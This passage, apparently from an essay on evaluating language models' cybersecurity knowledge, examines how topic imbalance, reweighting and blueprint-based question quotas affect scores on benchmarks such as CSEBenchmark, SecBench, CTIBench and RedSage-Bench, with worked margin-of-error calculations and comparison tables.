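But equal weights raise every model's score on CSEBenchmark by between 3.5 and 8.9 points, which can move a model past a pass mark. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, goes from 74.9% to 80.4% with the same answers. Wang and colleagues describe accuracy below 80% on a knowledge point as poor, and Keppler and colleagues used 80% as their pass mark for certification questions.

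Scores rise because weighting the topics equally also changes the mix of question types. Cloud questions, none of which are procedural, go from 2% of CSEBenchmark to 14%, and the procedural share of the whole set drops from 72% to 50%. The reweighted test is easier and less like the hands-on work that the models found hardest.

### When domain scores come apart

Training a model for particular security tasks can raise its scores on those tasks while leaving its other scores unchanged or even lowering them. *XekRung Technical Report* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, includes results for nine models on 15 security tests. Among them, Cisco's security model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, scored 74.1% on CTIBench's vulnerability-matching task, while the general-purpose Qwen3-8B scored 54.5%. On CSEBenchmark, Cisco's model scored 64.1% and Qwen3-8B scored 80.2%. In an average of those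 two tests, Cisco's model would score higher if vulnerability matching had more than about 45% of the weight.

XekRung-8B, Alibaba's security model, shows how much this can affect an average score. It beat Qwen3-8B by an average of 9.0 points over the 15 tests, but its lead averaged 27.9 points on the four CTIBench tasks and 2.2 on the other 11 tests. Zeng and colleagues had trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on three kinds of task: matching vulnerabilities to weaknesses, predicting how severe a vulnerability is, and picking out attack methods from reports. Three of the four CTIBench tasks test these same skills. The model may well be much better at them, but a buyer with other needs should expect an improvement closer to two points than nine.

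Part of XekRung's lead is also doubtful because the score reported for Qwen3-8B on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions looks too low. Zeng and colleagues report 37.6%, but Levi and colleagues measured 63.1% for the same model and Suryanto and colleagues measured 62.8%. The low figure probably comes from how Alibaba ran the test or read the answers. If Qwen3-8B had scored about 63%, XekRung's average lead would be roughly 7.3 points.

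The 15-test average also has an odd mix. It includes all four sizes of CyberMetric as separate tests, so CyberMetric makes up 27% of the result. Three other tests consist of CISSP questions.

General-purpose models can also rank differently from one question set to another. In Levi and colleagues' results, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B beat Qwen3-14B on SecEval, 67.7% to 61.5%, but scored lower on the CISSP practice questions, 79.8% to 86.4%. The difference in topics is one possible explanation. Governance's share of labels is about twice as large in the CISSP questions as in SecEval, while application security's share is a fifth as large.

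The evidence for that is weak. There seem to be only 198 CISSP questions, so the second gap amounts to 13 questions and could be chance. The sets also differ in format, since SecEval's questions can have several right answers. IBM's fine-tuned versions of the two models show the same pattern, but they come from the same families and answered the same questions, so they add little evidence.

The distance between the topic mixes also suggests that topic is not the main cause. SecEval and the CISSP questions are 0.31 apart by IBM's labels, and gpt-oss-20B's lead changed by 12.7 points between them. If each model's accuracy in a domain were the same in both sets, the lead would have to differ by at least 41 points (12.7 divided by 0.31) between some pair of domains. In SecBench, one model's lead over another varies by at most about 21 points across domains.

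A second reversal is harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-V3 beat Mistral Small 3.2 by 2.1 points on the 2,000-question CyberMetric and lost to it by 3.8 points on SecEval. But those two sets are only 0.22 apart in topic mix, so for topic alone to explain the reversal, the gap between the models would have to vary by about 27 points across domains, which is again implausibly large. Format and difficulty probably explain more of these reversals than topic does.

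### Reweighting and its limits

Reweighting means replacing the set's own topic mix with a target mix when computing the overall score:

S′ = Σₖ wₖ · aₖ

wₖ is the target share for domain k, and aₖ is the model's accuracy in that domain. Pollsters do much the same when they interview too few young people and give extra weight to those who answered. If each SecBench domain gets equal weight, each question on fundamental software and hardware counts about 5.3 times as much as before, and each security management question about two-thirds as much.

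The method doesn't require running the model again. It needs the model's accuracy in each domain, and either a single label for each question or a rule for dividing a question between several labels. It doesn't change the questions within a domain, so if all the cloud questions are about definitions, giving cloud more weight also gives definitions more weight.

Reweighting can't correct for a domain with no questions. IBM's labeller found no cloud questions in the CISSP practice set, for example. Suppose the target gives cloud security a weight of 20% and a model scores 86% on everything else. Its overall score could be anywhere from 69% (every cloud question wrong) to 89% (every one right). Dropping the empty domain and scaling up the other weights gives 86%, but this assumes the model would do as well on cloud security as on the rest, which the test didn't measure.

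Scores are noisy in domains with few questions. *SecEval* lists only 14 questions under cryptography, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The usual formula for that margin is only approximate with so few questions, but a more careful method gives a similarly wide range. If a model gets 11 of the 14 right, that method puts its true accuracy between 52% and 92%.

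Giving such a domain more weight brings its noise into the overall score. The margin of error for a reweighted score is:

1.96 × √(Σₖ wₖ² · aₖ(1 − aₖ) / nₖ)

where nₖ is the number of questions in domain k. Take a set of 2,000 questions with 14 in one domain, and a model that is 80% accurate throughout. The last column of the table gives the size of an ordinary, unweighted test with the same margin.

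| Weight on the 14-question domain | Margin for the overall score | Equivalent unweighted test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7%, its own share | 1.8 points | 2,000 questions |
| 10% | 2.6 points | About 890 questions |
| 30% | 6.4 points | About 150 questions |

At 30%, the reweighted score is about as precise as a score on 150 questions, even though the model answered 2,000. SecBench loses much less precision when reweighted because even its smallest domain has many questions. Weighting its domains equally increases GPT-4o's margin only from about 0.3 points to 0.4, and nearly half of the sampling variance then comes from the 2% of questions on fundamental software and hardware.

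Giving a small group of questions more weight also magnifies its faults, including any questions the labeller put there by mistake. In SecBench's short-answer results, for example, Llama-3-70B averaged 69 out of 100 on the Chinese questions but only 21 on the roughly 80 English ones. The smaller Llama-3-8B averaged 73 on the same English questions, so the larger model's result looks like a technical failure. That result has little effect on the published average of 68. Weighting the two languages equally would cut the average to 45, and a reader who saw only that figure would think the model was poor.

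Reweighting therefore works best for modest corrections to large sets. Before trusting a reweighted score, it helps to check how many questions each heavily weighted domain contains and to read some of them. If a domain has no questions, or almost none, someone has to write more.

### Quotas in RedSage-Bench

Suryanto and colleagues dealt with imbalance in RedSage-Bench when they chose the questions. They had language models write questions from collected documents, check them, and score each one out of 10. They kept those that scored above 8, then sampled at random within quotas to get 10,000 questions each on knowledge, skills and tools.

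The quotas made a large difference. Tool documentation, such as manual pages for commands, makes up 57% of the source text, skills material 25%, and knowledge material 18%. Writing a fixed number of questions per chunk would have kept roughly these proportions, so more than half the set would have been about tools.

| Model | Knowledge | Skills | Tools | Equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.6% | 91.4% | 87.0% | 88.7% |
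| RedSage-8B-Ins | 84.6% | 89.1% | 83.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.2% | 89.0% | 84.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 86.2% | 79.7% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74.7% | 80.9% | 75.6% | 77.1% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 75.8% | 80.9% | 71.6% | 76.1% |

All six models did best on skills. On the tool questions, they did much better on general commands than on the programs in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hundreds of hacking tools. GPT-5 scored 90.8% on commands and 83.1% on Kali.

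Suryanto and colleagues point out that their own model, RedSage-8B-Ins, beat the much larger Qwen3-32B on average. The 0.3-point lead could be chance even with 30,000 questions, and it depends on the knowledge questions, which make up a third of the test. Qwen3-32B scores higher on tools and would lead by 0.2 points on a test split evenly between skills and tools. Weighting knowledge, skills and tools equally matters more for Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct. It beats Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes from the same family as Foundation-Sec's base model, by 1.1 points on knowledge but trails it by 3.9 on tools.

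The only reason the paper gives for equal thirds is "taxonomic balance". An equal split is a sensible default for a public test with no particular user in mind, and it keeps the mix from depending on the length of the manuals. But it doesn't show that tools matter as much as knowledge in anyone's work.

The skills category, a third of the set, covers only offensive skills, from sources such as hacking tutorials and solutions to hacking challenges. There is no matching category for defensive skills such as investigating an alert. That is a strange choice for an assistant meant to support security operations, though the set would suit a test of attack knowledge better than most general sets do.

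The topics within each category also depend on the sources, because the quotas don't set them. Suryanto and colleagues collected about 1,000 NIST publications for training but took no questions from them. The framework questions come from catalogues of attacks and weaknesses and from OWASP's guides. As a result, RedSage-Bench probably covers governance much less than CyberMetric does, but nobody seems to have published a count by topic.

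### One target mix for each job

The weights in CSEBenchmark's comparison with six real jobs are better justified, because they follow from the job descriptions. For example, an Amazon job post listed experience in systems, network or application security. Wang and colleagues linked this to points such as Linux security concepts, types of denial-of-service attack (flooding a service until it stops working) and common attacks on websites. A model's match score for a job is its accuracy on the points the job requires.

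This amounts to six target mixes, one for each job.

| Job | Best match | Weakest area, with the best model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Google Senior Intelligence Analyst | GPT-4o | Security tools, 70 |
| Google Red Team Security Consultant | GPT-4o | Offensive security and red teaming, 79 |
| Amazon Privacy Engineer | GPT-4o and Deepseek-V3 | Incident response and specialist security, 76 |
| Amazon Security Engineer | GPT-4o and Deepseek-V3 | Security operations and incident response, 73 |
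| Amazon ISC Security Engineer | GPT-4o and Deepseek-V3 | None below 80 |
| Microsoft Red Team Security Engineer | GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B | Forensics and reverse engineering, 75 |

GPT-4o had the highest match score, or tied for it, in all six jobs, although Wang and colleagues stress that different models suit different jobs. The ranking for each job was also close to the overall ranking. This is roughly what one would expect from the SecBench pairs, because the job mixes overlap and the leading models were already within about a point of each other.

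The weakest areas are more useful than the match scores, because no single score can show where a model is weak, no matter how well the weights are chosen. A company hiring for the intelligence post would learn that even the best model scored only 70 on security tools, so a person should check that part of its work.

How much each requirement counts is also unclear. Wang and colleagues say they use the overall accuracy on the matched points, but they don't say whether each point or each question counts equally. The difference could be large, because programming points average about 420 questions each and cloud points about ten. If each question counts equally, the match score for a job that requires one programming point and one cloud point would depend almost entirely on programming.

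### Writing to a blueprint

Makers of professional exams decide the mix before they have any questions, using a plan called a blueprint that lists the domains and each one's share of the exam. The CISSP's domain weights are one example. Writers then produce questions to match those shares, so a long document or an easy topic can't account for too much of the exam.

A blueprint can also specify the kind of knowledge each question requires. The blueprint below, for a defender's assistant, uses invented figures, with the target shares taken from the first section.

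| Domain | Share | Recall | Procedural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, risk and compliance | 10% | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Detecting and responding to attacks | 50% | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Cloud and identity | 30% | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Exploitation and reverse engineering | 10% | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **350** | **650** | **1,000** |

The required size of the set depends on its smallest domain. If a usable score takes at least 100 questions and the smallest domain has a 10% share, the set needs at least 1,000 questions. The 30 procedural questions on governance would still be too few for a separate score, but with them the domain would no longer consist only of definitions.

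The quotas have to apply to the questions that pass review. If reviewers reject a third of the questions on reverse engineering and a tenth of those on governance, a set drafted with the right mix will no longer have it after review. To get 100 accepted questions on each topic, writers would need to draft about 150 on reverse engineering but only about 111 on governance.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the source texts skewed CSEBenchmark's mix of topics. A blueprint with a quota of 32 questions for each of the 345 knowledge points could have prevented this. The set would have been almost the same size, but with 192 questions on programming instead of 2,536 and 672 on cloud instead of 219. They would have needed more source material on cloud, since most of their cloud points rest on very short texts.

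People can answer only so many questions in an exam, and the result is usually just a pass or a fail, so it makes sense to set the number of questions on each topic by the topic's weight. A language model can answer thousands of questions, and its developers want to know where it is weak. Makers of question sets can therefore include enough questions on each topic to measure performance precisely, then apply the weights when calculating the overall score.

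Suppose the four domains in the blueprint had 250 questions each, still 1,000 in total, and the overall score used the target weights of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%. For a model that is 80% accurate in every domain, the margin would rise from 2.5 points to 3.0 on the overall score and from 3.5 points to 5.0 on the largest domain. But it would fall from 7.8 points to 5.0 on each of the two smallest domains, which are governance, and exploitation and reverse engineering.

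That seems a good trade-off for most purposes. It also makes mistakes in the target easier to fix, which matters because targets depend on judgement, and jobs and threats change. If the set's makers publish the accuracy and number of questions for each domain, a bank, a power company and a team testing for attack capability can each apply their own weights to the same answers.
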